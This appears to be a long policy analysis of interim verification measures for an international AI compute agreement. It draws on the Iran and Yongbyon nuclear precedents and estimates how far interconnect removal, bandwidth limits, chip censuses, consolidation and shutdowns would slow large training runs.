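The closest parallel to interconnect removal is a nuclear freeze that Iran accepted on 24 November 2013. A centrifuge spins uranium gas to concentrate the form of uranium that reactors and bombs use, and engineers pipe many centrifuges together into a cascade. Connecting cascades to each other makes enrichment to high concentrations more efficient. The agreement, the *Joint Plan of Action* (2013, US Treasury copy), required "No interconnections between cascades" at the underground Fordow plant, where four of the 16 cascades were enriching uranium.

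The centrifuges stayed where they were, and the plan restricted the connections between them. It also imposed several other limits:

- Iran would not enrich uranium above 5 per cent for six months.
- The 12 idle cascades at Fordow would stay idle, and Iran would not install additional centrifuges.
- Its factories would make new centrifuges only to replace damaged ones.
- Iran would dilute part of its stock of uranium enriched to 20 per cent and keep the rest as an oxide for reactor fuel.

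Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, could visit Fordow and the larger plant at Natanz every day to collect surveillance records. They also had managed access to the workshops that made and assembled centrifuges. When the plan took effect on 20 January 2014, the agency confirmed that Iran had stopped running interconnected cascades.

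If Iran had reconnected the pipes, it would still have had to feed in uranium and raise the enrichment level, and inspectors had a separate way to detect each of these steps. Interconnect removal on its own would offer less protection. To match the Iranian plan, the parties would also have to monitor the factories that make chips and networking equipment, and deal with models already trained, which correspond roughly to the uranium that Iran had to dilute.

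The plan let Iran continue its existing enrichment research, as long as the research was not designed to accumulate enriched uranium. That was a modest risk over six months because new centrifuges take years to develop. Research on training methods moves faster, so a similar exemption for AI would be more dangerous.

In return, the other governments suspended some sanctions and paused their efforts to cut Iran's oil sales further. They could reimpose the sanctions if Iran broke its word, so both sides had something to lose. The negotiators aimed to conclude a full agreement and start carrying it out within a year, but concluding it took nearly 20 months, until 14 July 2015, and they had to renew the six-month plan. The final text, published by the German Federal Foreign Office (2015), explicitly builds on the implementation of the interim plan. Of the five cases, this one most clearly did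 what an interim measure should do, though it ran well past its planned length.

### Yongbyon, 2007–2009

In July 2007 North Korea shut down the Yongbyon nuclear complex, where it had made plutonium for its bombs, and readmitted the IAEA. A few months later its workers began to disable the equipment under American supervision. They removed furnaces, lathes and drive mechanisms, cut pipes, and took out the wooden interior of the reactor's cooling tower. Siegfried Hecker, a nuclear scientist at Stanford University, inspected the work in February 2008, and his report appears in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *North Korea and Its Nuclear Program* (2008). By North Korea's count, 10 of 12 steps were complete.

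The aim was to make a restart harder but not impossible, and North Korea kept the removed equipment in storage. Hecker estimated that getting all the facilities running again would take 6 to 12 months. If workers finished unloading the reactor and the spare fuel was bent or sold, it would take 12 to 18 months. While the monitors were there, North Korea could not begin a restart without their knowledge.

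The trouble came from the wider deal that the measure was part of. Other countries had promised North Korea a million tons of heavy fuel oil or its equivalent, and by February North Korean officials said only 200,000 tons had been delivered. A Senate staff member on the trip agreed that deliveries were late. North Korea responded by unloading 30 fuel rods a day instead of 80. In August 2008 it stopped altogether, with 8 of the 11 steps on the American list complete, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Moves to Restart Key Nuclear Plant*. The parties also disagreed about how to verify North Korea's declaration of its nuclear activities, including whether inspectors could take samples. On 14 April 2009 North Korea told the inspectors to leave. The IAEA (2009) announced that they removed their seals and switched off their cameras the next day and had left by the 16th.

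After the inspectors left, outsiders knew much less. In June North Korea declared that it had reprocessed more than a third of its spent fuel, which means extracting the plutonium. Zhang (2009), in *Is North Korea’s reprocessing facility operating?*, noted that air samples and satellite images suggested the plant was idle. North Korea later announced that it had finished reprocessing all 8,000 rods by the end of August, in a statement quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *North Korean Plutonium* (2009). If that was true, it finished less than five months after the inspectors left. By Hecker's figures, the rods held 10 to 12 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about two bombs. Restarting the reactor took much longer. In December 2013, more than four years after the inspectors' departure, 38 North's *Major Development* (2013) described it as recently restarted.

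Yongbyon was also only part of the programme. In February 2008 North Korean officials told their American visitors that they had no uranium enrichment programme. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea’s Nuclear Weapons Development and Diplomacy* (2010) records that North Korea admitted to one in June 2009. The disablement had slowed plutonium production at known buildings but had done nothing about this second route to a bomb. Removing interconnects would likewise not affect covert compute.

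### Reversal time

The Yongbyon estimates suggest a way to compare interim measures. *Reversal time* is how long a party would need to undo a measure and resume the forbidden activity. The other side's warning is then roughly

warning = reversal time + time to finish the forbidden work − time to detect the reversal

As an illustration, if disconnected racks took 10 days to reconnect, a forbidden training run took 90 days and inspectors noticed within a week, the other side would have at least 93 days' warning. The measure is useful if the other side can respond effectively in that time, such as by restoring sanctions or resuming its own training.

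The calculation has to use the cheater's quickest route. At Yongbyon, making a bomb's worth of new plutonium meant restarting the reactor and running it for about a year, but extracting plutonium from fuel already there took only months. A state with disconnected racks might likewise find it quicker to improve an existing model than to train a new one.

| Case | Length | Main check | Reversal time | Outcome |
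|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium | 34 months | Each side's own instruments | Two weeks for a small American test | Soviet Union resumed testing openly |
| SALT I | Five years, then informal observance | Satellites and a joint commission | Longer than building a new launcher | Mostly kept, with disputes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 51 months from signature | None until entry into force | None, since stockpiles stayed in place | Took effect and exposed a hidden stockpile |
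| Iran | About 20 months | Daily access for inspectors | Probably short, since centrifuges stayed in place | Led to a full agreement |
| Yongbyon | About 17 months of disablement | Monitors on site | Estimated at 6 to 12 months | North Korea expelled the monitors |

Agreements that would have taken longer to reverse were not reliably more successful. Iran could probably have undone its freeze faster than North Korea could have restarted Yongbyon, yet the Iranian plan held and the North Korean one failed. The difference was mainly political, though five cases are too few to separate the effects of politics from those of reversal time. Reversal time determines how much warning the other side gets if an agreement breaks down for political reasons.

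Small extra steps can make a restart take much longer. Hecker thought bending North Korea's spare fuel rods would add several months, and selling them abroad would add about a year. In a data centre, the equivalent would be to destroy the removed cables and switches or ship them out of the country instead of keeping them in a storeroom.

The joint commission for SALT I agreed procedures for dismantling launchers so that reactivating one would take substantially longer than building a new one. Further demolition would gain nothing, because a cheater would build a new launcher instead. Applying the same rule to interconnect removal would shift attention from the disconnected racks to the supply of new networking equipment.

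### Where the analogy with AI fails

Chips are far more numerous than anything these agreements limited. SALT I capped Soviet submarine launchers at 950 and Fordow had 16 centrifuge cascades, while Google alone has an estimated 30,000 racks. Miscounting silos by a small percentage meant an error of only a handful, but the same percentage of the world's chips could be enough for a large training run.

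Most of those chips also have legitimate customers. A missile silo has one purpose, so an observer who finds a new one learns nearly everything that matters. Daley draws on work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who contrast missiles with biotechnology, where the same fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. AI data centres fall between the two because they are easy to see but have many uses. Shutting them all down, as North Korea shut Yongbyon, would harm much of the economy, so an interim measure for AI has to leave them running.

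A cap on training computation becomes less restrictive after the parties have agreed to it, because better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same number of operations. Limits on explosive yield don't have this problem, since a five-kiloton explosion released as much energy in 1968 as in 1958. If the computation needed for a given level of capability halved every eight months, a training run at the cap would, after two years, match one that had originally needed eight times as much computation. Daley adds that models can gain abilities without a new training run by using more computation at inference.

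This also makes reversal time less stable. North Korea was not allowed to maintain its disabled equipment, so Hecker expected a restart to become harder over time. With AI, the reversal time could shrink as researchers improve training methods. If they cut the illustrative 90-day run to 30 days, the warning would fall from 93 days to 33, even with every cable still disconnected. An interim measure for AI would need regular review, with limits that tighten as methods improve.

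The old procedures were also slow. The question about the unfamiliar Soviet silos took more than three years to settle, and the Soviet Union could finish dismantling its launchers after the deadline without lasting harm. A restarted Yongbyon would have produced about one bomb's worth of plutonium a year. But an AI training run may take a few months, and the trained model can be copied at once to other machines, so it may be too late to undo the violation by the time a commission meets. Daley argues that detecting a run after the model has been copied gives the other side information but no warning. The Group of Scientific Experts, which developed the monitoring concepts for the later comprehensive test ban, worked for two decades. For AI, Daley instead wants short cycles of joint testing, a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties agreed in advance.

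The incentive to keep a bargain may be weaker too. By the time of SALT I in 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other, and a few extra missiles would not have changed that. Daley notes that an AI race might offer the winner a lasting monopoly. A government that believed this would have more reason to cheat during the preparation period than either superpower had then, and less reason to sign if it was already ahead.

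## Would disconnecting server racks stop large training runs?

Removing the cables between racks would do little on its own to stop a large training run, because the remaining network is usually fast enough to carry the gradients. The measure would work much better if the parties also limited how fast data can enter and leave each rack. The improvement would depend on the limit they choose and on how well developers can train when their racks rarely exchange data.

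### What workers would remove

To disconnect the racks in a 128-rack cluster with Nvidia's standard layout, workers would unplug 9,216 cables at the rack end. According to NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD*, a GB200 rack holds 72 AI chips in 18 trays, and each tray has four ports for traffic to other racks, which makes 72 cables per rack. The cables lead to a separate set of switches, and NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* lists 1,040 of these, in three layers, for a cluster of this size. Workers would also remove the switches if the disconnection had to last longer.

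Three other networks would stay. One consists of links built into the back of each rack, which join its chips so tightly that they work almost as one machine. Another is the frontend network, which runs over its own Ethernet cables. Staff would use the third, a slower management network, to monitor and restart the equipment.

In this design the network ports are on the front of the rack, so an inspector can see whether the interconnect ports are empty without learning anything about the owner's models or data. Scher and Thiergart propose random visits, with security cameras covering the time between them. Other data centres would be harder to inspect. Cankaya warns that AI data centres have no standard network and that some operators send several kinds of traffic through the same switches. An inspector there would have to trace every path out of a rack. To block hidden radio links, Scher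 and Thiergart suggest enclosing each group of chips in a metal cage.

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how long reconnecting the racks would take, but the time needed to build a whole cluster gives an upper bound. Nvidia advertises that its standard design cuts deployment from months to weeks. According to CUDO Compute's *Building for 70% AI-driven demand*, xAI brought the first 100,000 chips of its Memphis data centre online in 122 days, which included much more work than connecting cables. If a technician could reconnect and test one cable in five minutes, a crew of 50 would finish the 128 racks in about 15 hours of work. Reconnecting them would therefore probably take days if the cables and switches are still in the building. If they have been destroyed or shipped abroad, the owner would first have to find 1,040 new switches.

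Scher and Thiergart count this ease of reversal as both a strength and a weakness. A government may be more willing to accept a measure that it can undo, but a new government could also abandon it within days. As with Iran's disconnected centrifuge cascades, much depends on having inspectors present to notice if the equipment is reconnected.

### What inference would lose

Most inference would continue as before, because a modern rack can hold a very large model. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design for limiting the data that racks exchange, assumes that today's largest models have about 6 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, such a model takes up 6 terabytes, less than half of the 13.5 terabytes of fast memory on the chips in a GB200 rack. A Cisco guide to a range of Lenovo servers describes the interconnect adapters as optional for pure inference,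 but recommends at least 200 gigabits a second per chip for training.

Some operators use the interconnect for inference. One rack may process the prompts while another generates the answers, so large intermediate results have to move from the first to the second. Without the interconnect, both jobs would have to happen in the same rack. Operators would need to rewrite some software, and inference would probably be somewhat less efficient.

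Older data centres would lose more. In an H100 server the fastest links join only eight chips, and Scher and Thiergart note that Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, does not fit into one such server at two bytes per parameter. If workers disconnected all the servers from each other, the owner could not run the model in that form. Scher and Thiergart would therefore leave groups of about 128 chips connected, roughly one rack's worth of H100s, and cut the links between groups.

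Owners could also no longer do legitimate work that spans many racks, such as training models below the agreed cap or running large weather simulations. An agreement could leave a few monitored clusters connected for this work.

### The network left behind

Rough estimates put the interconnect at about 4 terabytes a second per rack and the frontend network at about 1. Nvidia's specifications bear this out fairly well. Each of the 18 trays has four interconnect ports of 400 gigabits a second, and there are eight bits in a byte, so the rack total is

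18 × 4 × 400 ÷ 8 = 3,600 gigabytes a second, or 3.6 terabytes.

Clymer gives the speed of these cables as 400 gigabytes a second, which looks like a slip for gigabits. Each tray also has four frontend ports of 200 gigabits a second, which add up to 1.8 terabytes a second per rack. The frontend switches cannot serve every port at full speed at once. Nvidia gives a ratio of 5 to 3, which would reduce the usable total to about 1.1 terabytes a second.

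At one byte per parameter, the gradient of a trillion-parameter model is 1 terabyte. Sending it would take about 0.3 seconds over the interconnect and about 0.9 seconds over the frontend network. If a training step takes ten seconds, the racks could exchange gradients over either network while they calculate, so using the frontend network would barely slow training. Engineers would have to adapt their software, and the training traffic would compete with ordinary use of the network, but neither problem would delay a determined state for long.

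The gap between the two networks is wider in older equipment. A white paper from the server maker Supermicro describes eight-chip machines with eight interconnect ports of 400 gigabits a second and two frontend ports of 200, a bandwidth ratio of 8 to 1. A hundred chips in such servers would still have about 600 gigabytes a second of frontend capacity, more than twice the 260 gigabytes a second that Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimated for training DeepSeek-R1.

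Newer equipment will not solve the problem. The GB300, Nvidia's next rack after the GB200, has the same frontend connection, according to the company's *Data Center Architecture*. AMD's *AI Networking Built for Scale* reports that network bandwidth has roughly doubled every two years. Removing the interconnect is still worthwhile because it leaves fewer paths to watch, but the parties would also have to slow down the frontend network.

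### How tight could a bandwidth limit be?

Suppose the parties set a bandwidth limit of 10 megabytes a second for each rack. Sending the same trillion-parameter gradient would then take

1 terabyte ÷ 10 megabytes a second = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

A large run may need 100,000 training steps, so the exchanges alone would take more than 300 years. Ordinary training would be hopeless.

The lower the limit, the harder it is to train, but inference needs some bandwidth too. In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, Clymer argues for 100 kilobytes a second, based on Google's traffic. Google was processing 480 trillion tokens of text a month in late 2025, on its estimated 30,000 racks. Clymer converts this into 12 billion tokens per rack per second, which can't be right. A month has about 2.6 million seconds, so the correct figure is

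480 trillion ÷ 30,000 racks ÷ 2.6 million seconds ≈ 6,000 tokens per rack per second.

The figure of 12 billion is closer to what a rack would process in a month. Clymer's estimate of the resulting traffic, 20 kilobytes a second, is still about right, since a token of text takes three or four bytes. A limit of 100 kilobytes a second would be five times the average traffic.

The average is misleading because it includes chips that were training models, sitting idle or doing something else. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimated that 72 busy chips would need 1.4 megabytes a second, which is 14 times Clymer's limit. Scher and Thiergart think text could be compressed to less than one bit per token, and at one bit the same 72 chips would need only 90 kilobytes a second. Operators would have to use some computing power for the compression, and they would have almost no bandwidth for anything but text.

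Images need much more bandwidth than text. In a small test, Sarbakysh and Moskvin generated one picture every two seconds, and the traffic peaked at about 700 kilobytes a second. Short videos caused less traffic because each took so long to compute. Lucid Computing estimates that a full rack reading mostly images could take in 30 to 60 megabytes a second. It recommends a limit of 125 megabytes a second, which is more than a thousand times Clymer's limit and which an honest operator should not notice. Scher and Thiergart, who calculated a limit of 125 kilobytes a second, accept that many racks might have to handle only text. Others could handle images under closer supervision.

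Slow connections would also make models hard to load. Copying Llama 3.1 405B into a rack at 125 kilobytes a second would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart would let racks use a fast connection occasionally, for example once every 48 hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest sending each model first to a server that the other state trusts. The server would check that the model is on the approved list and pass it on. Loading a model sends data only one way, unlike the exchange of gradients.

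Lucid Computing's version would require the most of AI companies. A rack would only receive requests and return answers. When an AI agent needs to search the web or run a program, it would send a short instruction to a computer outside the rack, which would carry it out and return the result as a new request. Lucid considers this a modest change for companies that mainly serve text. It would be much more disruptive for researchers who install software on the machines or work directly with stored data.

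### Enforcing the limit

Software is the quickest way to enforce a limit, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin think a team could install it in a few person-weeks. Their program raised an alarm when traffic passed 1 megabyte a second. It would be useful for companies wanting to show good faith, but it ran on the owner's machines, so the owner could easily falsify the readings. Two hostile governments would need equipment that neither could secretly alter.

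An ordinary slow cable may be enough at first. Clymer suggests replacing the fast cables with copper ones that run at normal internet speeds, around 100 megabytes a second. A standard gigabit Ethernet link carries at most 125 megabytes a second, the limit Lucid recommends, and an inspector could identify one without knowing anything about the data. All traffic would have to pass through this link, including traffic from the management network, which also has gigabit ports and could otherwise carry the same amount again.

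Stricter limits, or equipment that switches between a slow and a fast setting under supervision, would take longer. Scher and Thiergart expected this to take less than two years. Lucid proposes installing two limiters in series, one made by each side, so that either limiter could enforce the limit even if the other had been rigged. It hasn't yet built the system or tested it against attacks. An agreement could therefore start with removed interconnects and slow cables, then tighten the limits as better equipment became available.

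### Training with little communication

The calculation of 300 years assumes that the racks exchange a full gradient after every step. Researchers have developed *low-communication training* to avoid this, mainly because they want to use data centres that are far apart. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. Each copy of the model trains alone for a number of steps, H, and then reports how far its parameters have moved. With M copies, the average movement is

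Δ = (1/M) × Σ (old parameters − new parameters of copy m)

A second update rule treats Δ as a gradient and applies it to the shared model with some momentum from earlier rounds. Every copy then receives the result. If H is 500, the racks communicate 500 times less often. But the copies diverge between rounds, and averaging them may give a worse model than ordinary training would.

Streaming DiLoCo, a later version, divides the model into fragments and sends them in turn while training continues, so the racks don't have to wait for one huge transfer. It can also send each number in only four bits. Scher and Thiergart cite a method from other researchers that compressed gradients much further, by a factor of 117, without hurting the result, though only when adjusting an existing model. They assume that a developer could cut the data sent 100-fold by exchanging it less often and another 100-fold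 by compressing it, for a 10,000-fold reduction in all.

The largest example discussed in this debate is Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters. Its developers trained 20 copies, which exchanged updates every 30 steps and compressed them 146 times relative to four bytes per parameter. Applied to a trillion parameters, the same compression gives an update of about 27 gigabytes. If the racks stop to send it, the slowdown is roughly

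slowdown = 1 + S / (B × H × t)

where S is the size of the update, B the bandwidth limit, H the number of steps between exchanges and t the length of a step. At 10 megabytes a second the update takes about 46 minutes to send, after only five minutes of training (30 steps of ten seconds each). Training would be about ten times slower.

| Limit | Proposed by | Time to send 1 TB uncompressed | Slowdown with Covenant-72B's methods |
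|---|---|---|---|
| 125 MB/s | Lucid Computing | 2.2 hours | Less than 2 times |
| 10 MB/s | Illustrative | 28 hours | About 10 times |
| 1 MB/s | Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 12 days | About 90 times |
| 125 KB/s | Scher and Thiergart | 93 days | About 730 times |
| 100 KB/s | Clymer | 116 days | About 900 times |

These figures hold only if Covenant-72B's methods would work on a model 14 times larger. They could also understate what a developer can do. With the savings that Scher and Thiergart assume, training at 10 megabytes a second would slow by a factor of about 3 instead of 10. If the copies could go 500 steps between exchanges with Covenant-72B's compression, the factor would be about 1.5, which is hardly a restriction. The slowdown therefore depends heavily on how long the copies can train between exchanges.

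### Does it work for large models?

DiLoCo's developers matched ordinary training with 500 steps between exchanges, but on a model of only 150 million parameters. Scher and Thiergart report that a later team tried 1.1 billion parameters and got slightly worse results with 125 steps between exchanges and clearly worse results with 500. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) found that 1,000 steps between exchanges did little harm to a model of 160 million parameters but made models of 600 million and 1.5 billion parameters noticeably worse. The paper measured quality by perplexity, which is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. After 10 billion tokens, standard DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 18.7 with exchanges every 100 steps, 22.7 with every 500 and 28.2 with every 1,000.

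Shorter intervals have worked better. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues at Google trained eight copies that exchanged each fragment of the model once every 24 steps. The results matched ordinary training at 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. In their longest test, a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8 on a set of text benchmarks, against 70.1 for ordinary training. The method needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth. It was designed to keep training going when chips fail, with saving bandwidth as a side benefit, so the researchers may not have reduced bandwidth as far as they could.

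They also found that the method does better relative to ordinary training as models grow. This seems to contradict *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, but the two papers used very different intervals between merges. Together they suggest that large models tolerate intervals of a few dozen steps well and intervals of many hundreds badly. If so, the tenfold estimate at 10 megabytes a second is reasonable for today's methods, and Clymer overestimates how much developers can save by merging infrequently. Clymer puts the savings at a thousandfold or more, based partly on the original DiLoCo results.

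It is also unclear whether the method would work as well with many more copies. These experiments used between 4 and 20, whereas a developer with thousands of disconnected racks would need hundreds or thousands of copies to use them all. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* cites earlier work in which DiLoCo got worse as the number of copies grew. Covenant-72B has not been directly compared with the same model trained in the ordinary way, so nobody knows how much using 20 copies reduced its quality.

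Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested DiLoCo against their own monitoring program. They trained a model of 8 billion parameters on two machines, exchanging data every 500 steps, and total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The exchanges still came in bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes a second, far above the alarm level of 1 megabyte a second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call this a naive attempt at evasion, and a serious one would be harder to spot. Unlike monitoring, a hard limit slows the traffic even if nobody recognises it.

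### Models too big for one rack

All these methods assume that each rack, or group of connected chips, can hold a complete copy of the model while training it. Training takes more memory than inference because the chips also have to store the gradient and other running totals. Lucid Computing puts the requirement at 8 to 16 bytes per parameter, so a trillion-parameter model would need 8 to 16 terabytes. A GB200 rack can just about hold that, with 13.5 terabytes of fast memory and 17 of slower memory. A model of 6 trillion parameters would need at least 48 terabytes, so it would have to be spread across several racks.

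Racks that share a model have to communicate constantly. If each rack holds a few of the model's layers, every token's intermediate results must pass from rack to rack. Scher and Thiergart give an example with 128 groups of 128 chips. Each token produces 5,000 two-byte numbers at every crossing, so a limit of 125 kilobytes a second lets through 12.5 tokens a second. Even if compression improved this a hundredfold, training would be about 2,000 times slower than it was for Llama 3.1 405B. With a limit of 10 megabytes a second, the same calculation gives a slowdown of about 26 times.

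Lucid's design makes this kind of training harder still by sending each request to a random rack, so the owner cannot direct data to the rack that needs it. For a model of 60 trillion parameters, ten times the assumed size of today's largest, Lucid estimates a slowdown of at least 350 times under its loose limit of 125 megabytes a second. The slowdown would be about 140 times if two unproven techniques both worked, and as little as 25 times if the owner controlled which racks received which requests, a control that Lucid would give to the auditors.

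These estimates need independent checking, because an AI model wrote the appendix that contains them and Lucid sells verification technology. They cover only models much larger than the racks were meant to serve. Lucid says the design does not address models that fit in a single rack, or further training of existing models. A developer might also decide that a 60-trillion-parameter model isn't worth the trouble and use the same computing power to train a smaller one for longer.

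### Work that needs few connections

Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked, needs much less communication than training on text, so network limits may slow it far less. This is the main reason Clymer expects such limits to have little effect on their own and would want memory wipes or recomputation added later. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test reinforcement learning and leave open whether the mechanism would work for such methods.

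Disconnecting racks would hardly affect research on small models, because a rack can train a small model alone and send out only the results, which might be a few pages of numbers. A rack of 100 H100-equivalents would need roughly three months to train a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, far longer than the few hours Clymer suggests. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, and such a rack performs about 4 × 10¹⁶ a second during training.

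Researchers could still run many experiments with smaller models on disconnected racks. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token. A model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 30 billion tokens needs about 2.7 × 10²⁰ operations, which would take one rack just under two hours. A company with 3,000 disconnected racks could run more than 30,000 such experiments a day. Many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, and researchers would have trouble checking which ones fail. But they could keep improving their training methods, including the low-communication methods that weaken the limit.

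Such experiments are small enough to be legal under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. But a completely isolated rack running at 4 × 10¹⁶ operations a second could exceed the draft's cap of 10²⁴ operations in about 290 days. Lucid puts a GB200 rack at 2.88 × 10¹⁷ operations a second in less precise arithmetic, which would cut the time to 40 days. The resulting model would be small by current standards, but training it would break the agreement.

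### How much time would it buy?

The measure works best against runs in which thousands of racks train one very large new model on text, which is how most of the leading models were produced. Lucid gives the example of a run of 10²⁷ operations, which 3,000 racks would finish in about 96 days with every cable in place. A limit of 10 megabytes a second would make the run ten times slower, stretching it to 2.6 years, and a limit of 1 megabyte a second would make it 90 times slower, stretching it to about 24 years. The verification devices would probably take 20 to 28 months to arrive, so the first limit would just about cover the wait and the second would cover it comfortably.

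A developer under such limits could still train a smaller model. Over two years, 3,000 racks could perform about 7.6 × 10²⁷ operations at full speed. A tenfold slowdown would leave the equivalent of 7.6 × 10²⁶, and a ninetyfold one would leave more than 8 × 10²⁵, still over 80 times the proposed cap of 10²⁴. Bandwidth limits can therefore hold back the largest runs, but they cannot enforce that cap on an owner with thousands of racks, and they do not affect covert compute.

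How long the slowdown lasts depends on how quickly researchers can reduce the communication that training needs. At 10 megabytes a second, a tenfold reduction would remove most of the slowdown, and some published methods may already achieve part of that. At 1 megabyte a second, developers would need to cut communication almost a hundredfold. Scher and Thiergart doubt that training will ever need as little communication as inference, but Clymer sees no fundamental reason why it couldn't.

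The gap between the bandwidth needed for training and for inference is also narrowing because inference needs more than it used to. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart calculated that 128 chips running a large model needed 85 kilobytes a second. Two years later, Sarbakysh and Moskvin's estimate for 72 chips was about 16 times higher, because newer chips and models produce text much faster. A limit that was generous when the parties signed could soon slow down ordinary users, who would press for a looser one just as better training methods made a tighter one necessary.

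If the parties removed interconnects and limited data transfer to about 1 megabyte a second, they could reasonably expect to delay new, very large models trained on text for a year, and perhaps for the whole preparation period if research on training methods stays slow. If AI is already doing much of that research, they would have to review the limit every few months.

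## What else could be put in place at once?

Interconnect removal and bandwidth limits would hardly affect small experiments or reinforcement learning, and would do nothing about covert compute. Governments could partly fill these gaps with other measures that need no new device. They could count the chips, gather them at fewer sites, switch some off, stop building data centres, search for hidden data centres from above, and place foreign inspectors inside AI companies. Most of these measures would be quick to start because they rely on paperwork, guards and visits, but some would reveal far more information than removing interconnects does.

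### A chip census

A census compares the number of chips that factories have made with the number that owners declare:

unaccounted chips = chips made − chips declared − chips destroyed under supervision

To find out how many chips have been made, Scher and colleagues would collect several years of sales records from chip companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell and Lenovo. Owners would separately file a register of their chips' locations, types, quantities and serial numbers, update it every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

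Inspectors can test the register without counting every chip. Suppose an owner declares 30,000 racks and 1 per cent of them are not in their registered locations. If inspectors visit 300 racks at random, they have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one out of place. They can then fix numbered seals to the racks and point cameras at the doors, so that later visits are mostly spent checking the seals. The IAEA already does this at nuclear sites, with more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 cameras.

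Sampling can catch an owner whose declared chips have gone missing, but only the production and sales records can reveal chips that the owner never declared. *How to Catch a GPU*, by Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory, gives an idea of how complete those records are, using figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide, public sources link 15.7 million to a particular company. Chinese owners hold another 1.12 million, and smaller or unknown owners hold about 3.4 million. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, which would leave around a million unaccounted for.

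Governments should be able to count chips more accurately than outside researchers because they can force companies to hand over their records. Smuggled chips are harder to count because the sales records name the wrong owner. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even without smuggling, an error of 1 per cent in the world total would be about 200,000 chips, enough for a very large training run.

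New chips are much easier to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the specialised memory, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced machines for printing the circuits. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that make leading AI chips. Inspectors could track each chip from these factories to a declared data centre, and governments could halt production wherever inspectors were not allowed to do so. Any hidden stock of chips could then hardly grow, and it would lose value over time because AI chips usually stay in use for only a few years.

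Scher and colleagues propose a timetable that starts with the largest clusters:

- On the first day, inspectors would start monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents.
- By day 10 they would have reached those above 1,000.
- By day 100 they would have reached those above 100.
- Clusters between 16 and 100 would take up to two years.

The first dates are plausible only because intelligence agencies probably already know where the big sites are and the plan assumes that governments have prepared. The draft treaty in the same document is stricter, giving states 120 days to register every cluster above 16. Judging by the timetable, many would miss that deadline.

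The cost would be modest. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends the similar rules in *Plan A* and guesses they would raise chip prices by a few per cent. It compares them to American controls on addictive medicines, which require factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections. Some of the paperwork already exists, because in January 2026 the Trump administration required chipmakers to check the identity of certain customers and make sure those customers do the same with their own. A census would show rivals how much computing power each company and government has, and where, but nothing about their models or methods.

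### Moving chips to fewer sites

The number of sites determines how many inspectors the parties need. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than a tenth of a megawatt, enough for one rack. Many of these contain no AI chips, but someone would have to check. The IAEA monitors about 700 nuclear facilities, which is comparable to the number of large data centres. Including the small ones could mean monitoring 14 to 43 times as many sites as the IAEA does.

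Scher and colleagues would therefore leave the largest clusters where they are and move those below 1,000 H100-equivalents into guarded facilities. The owners would keep their chips and use them remotely, as cloud customers do today. Governments could offer to buy the chips or subsidise the electricity. Inspectors would travel with large shipments and should be able to reach every site within 12 hours of landing at an international airport.

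The draft allows 120 days for all this, but the receiving sites need spare space, power and cooling, and Scher and colleagues concede that some sites would have to be built first. A phased move would also give a dishonest state more time to hide chips, so it would make sense to count and seal the small clusters before moving them.

Consolidation makes violations much easier to prove. Once the parties have banned clusters above 16 H100-equivalents outside the listed sites, finding such a cluster is enough to prove a violation. Inspectors don't have to work out what it was computing, and they don't need a verification device to recognise it.

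### Switching chips off

A rack without power cannot train anything, and an inspector can confirm that it is off without seeing any data. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, owners would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify. Inspectors would then make sure the chips stayed off, for example by sealing the power supply or moving the racks into guarded storage. A government could start switching off chips within days. Koopmanschap and Barten regard complete shutdown as the last resort that would keep declared compute under control even if every other check failed.

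A partial shutdown slows all work on the chips in proportion. If an owner switches off 90 per cent of its racks, a training run that would have used the whole fleet takes ten times as long, about the same slowdown as from a bandwidth limit of 10 megabytes a second. Unlike that limit, the shutdown slows small experiments and reinforcement learning just as much, and the owner can't get around it with low-communication training. But it also removes nine-tenths of the capacity for inference. The owner could respond by using all the remaining chips for training. If training had previously taken up half the fleet, it would then be only five times slower.

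Idle chips are also expensive. According to Epoch AI's data centre *Methodology*, the servers and networks for one gigawatt of computing equipment cost about $26 billion. If they last five years, switching them off for one year wastes roughly $5 billion, not counting lost sales or losses to businesses that depend on the models. Scher and colleagues decided against a general shutdown to preserve the benefits of existing AI. Switching off is better suited to particular groups of chips, such as those awaiting a first inspection, those in military sites closed to foreigners, and old ones that owners would soon replace anyway.

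### A freeze on new capacity

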